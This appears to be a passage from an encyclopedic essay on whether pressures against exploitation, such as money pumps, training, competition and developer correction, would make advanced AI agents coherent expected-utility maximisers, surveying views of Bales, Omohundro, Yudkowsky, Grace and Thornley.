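Bales notes that natural losses give an agent a reason to remove only those cycles that its surroundings are likely to trigger. An agent can keep going round a cycle only if its surroundings repeatedly let it exchange what it has for the next option. Such exchanges are common when the options are places or easily traded goods, but rare when choices are hard to undo, such as where to build a bridge.

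### Training and competition

Developers train and select the systems they use, so they don't need to rely on an agent to repair itself. Bales describes several pressures that could make exploitable behaviour less common. People work to make systems more capable, companies keep and improve the most successful ones, and AI systems increasingly help to train other AI systems. If exploitability makes a system worse at its tasks, these pressures should all tend to reduce it.

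Reinforcement learning is the clearest mechanism that could push an agent towards expected-utility maximisation, because it usually gives no reward for cycling through the same options. But training acts on behaviour, so an agent might learn to avoid such cycles in one setting while keeping cyclic preferences elsewhere. The pressure is also strongest in situations that resemble training. More capable language models show fewer preference cycles on some tasks, which fits this account but doesn't show which part of their training was responsible.

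Bales gives several reasons to doubt that these pressures would remove every cycle. The first is that successful institutions still have cycles. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can lead to Condorcet's cycle. Democracies can have a similar problem over time, if one government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Bales infers that the resulting losses are either small or outweighed by the benefits of deciding in these ways.

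The comparison with AI systems is imperfect. Shareholders and citizens have a reason to vote even if voting sometimes produces cycles, because they want a say in decisions. The developer of a single agent may have no such reason to accept cycles. A board can also avoid losses by refusing to reopen questions it has settled. Still, the example shows that competition can leave the structure of an agent's preferences unchanged if the agent has another way to avoid losses.

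A cycle also does the agent no harm until an exploiter or the agent's surroundings trigger it. An exploiter would have to know about the cycle, want to take advantage of it, and control the relevant goods. Someone who discovered that an AI system had cyclic preferences about a rare mineral could not profit without access to the mineral. But an AI system's weaknesses may be easier to find than a person's. Bales mentions that an adversary might obtain the system's source code. The adversary could then search the code for cycles before making the first offer.

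Even an agent that satisfied all the axioms would be open to most ordinary kinds of exploitation. Fraudsters rely on false information, skilled investors on knowing more than the people they trade with, and powerful states on threats. None of them needs a victim with cyclic preferences. A developer with limited time might therefore protect a system better by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences more consistent. This argument is weaker if the system will make thousands of automatic trades, because even a small repeated loss would then matter.

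Consistency also takes computing power. An agent that describes its options by 30 yes-or-no features distinguishes more than a billion options, which form over 10¹⁷ pairs, so it could not check its preferences one pair at a time. Bales writes that always acting as an expected-utility maximiser is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. The economist Modibo Camara showed in 2022 that this problem arises for a large class of utility functions. An agent with such a function may have to maximise it only approximately, or satisfy the axioms while making choices that score far below the best available on that function.

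These results are a stronger argument against full expected-utility maximisation than against transitivity. An agent can have transitive preferences without checking pairs of options if it scores each option and picks the highest. The score may be a poor guide to what the agent or its developers want, but it can't produce a cycle as long as an option's score doesn't depend on the alternatives. The main drawback of avoiding cycles is therefore what the agent loses by relying on such a score.

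Greater intelligence might even make consistency harder. An agent that notices more differences can have more detailed preferences, which leaves more room for them to conflict. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. The grey jays whose choices formed a cycle are a counterexample, and Bales does not consider the argument decisive.

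### Designers with their own preferences

Developers can also correct particular faults. Yudkowsky observes that an AI system's programmers would rather not have it spend money on circular taxi rides. Unlike the agent, the programmers have a basis for choosing among the repairs in the table. If they themselves prefer A to B and B to C, they can give the system that ranking without caring that the original agent would have objected.

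But then the developers' preferences determine the result, and the value of coherence may add little. AI Impacts notes that developers would presumably want the system to share their preferences anyway, which would make the system only as coherent as they are. A developer who trains a system on the pooled judgements of many people may be aiming at majority preferences that contain a cycle. Some developers may also want a system without a utility function, as Thornley does when he proposes preferential gaps between lives of different lengths. The developers he has in mind would correct a cycle that made the system waste money but try to keep the gaps.

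### From full maximisation to a local tendency

Omohundro defends the strongest conclusion, that self-improving systems of every design will approach the behaviour of a rational economic agent, mainly by examining themselves. His condition that repairs must not take too many resources allows exceptions, but he treats full maximisation as the limit of the process.

Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, on Arbital, argues that if people can easily predict where an agent will violate the axioms, strong and general enough optimisation should already have removed that violation. The agent might still go in circles where avoiding this would take too much computation, but people would not be able to see those cases either, so it would make sense for them to treat the agent as if it had coherent preferences.

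This version survives the objection about how much computation coherence takes, because it doesn't require perfect coherence. It does require the process that improves the agent to be at least as good as people at finding such flaws. Yudkowsky allows that a system might become powerful in some other way, for example by running a fixed set of algorithms on a lot of hardware. He gave a 75 per cent probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimisation. His conclusion also doesn't rule out that other AI systems might find and exploit a cycle that no person could predict.

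Grace argues that agents face a pressure towards coherence, but doesn't claim that they will always become coherent. She expects an agent that becomes more coherent to end up much like its former self, but less conflicted. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue ones, it will probably settle on a figure such as 12, rather than develop an unrelated desire. She also thinks that coherent agents waste less effort. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities will introduce policies and then abandon them, so it will make less progress in any direction than if it had kept one of those chief executives.

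Grace infers from these two claims that agents will usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. This answers part of Shah's objection that an agent that only twitches also maximises some utility function. Such agents are possible, but systems that start by wanting ordinary things, such as money or points in a game, are unlikely to turn into them. The inference seems right for an agent that values red balls inconsistently, because the compromise lies between its existing values. It is weaker for a strict cycle of three options, which has no middle value to settle on and where each repair reverses a different preference. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and says it may often be too weak to matter.

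Thornley concludes that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced agents to maximise expected utility, since an agent with preferential gaps can avoid them by following a suitable policy. The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* is more sceptical, arguing that neither people nor other animals behave like expected-utility maximisers, that deep learning is unlikely to produce them, and that strong coherence may conflict with the way general intelligence works.

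Bales rejects the original argument but accepts a weaker one. He thinks that pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, though not necessarily closely, especially in situations that they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them. On this view, a trading system might have consistent preferences about the goods it trades every day, because cyclic preferences there would cost its owner money, but still have cyclic preferences among options it rarely or never faces.
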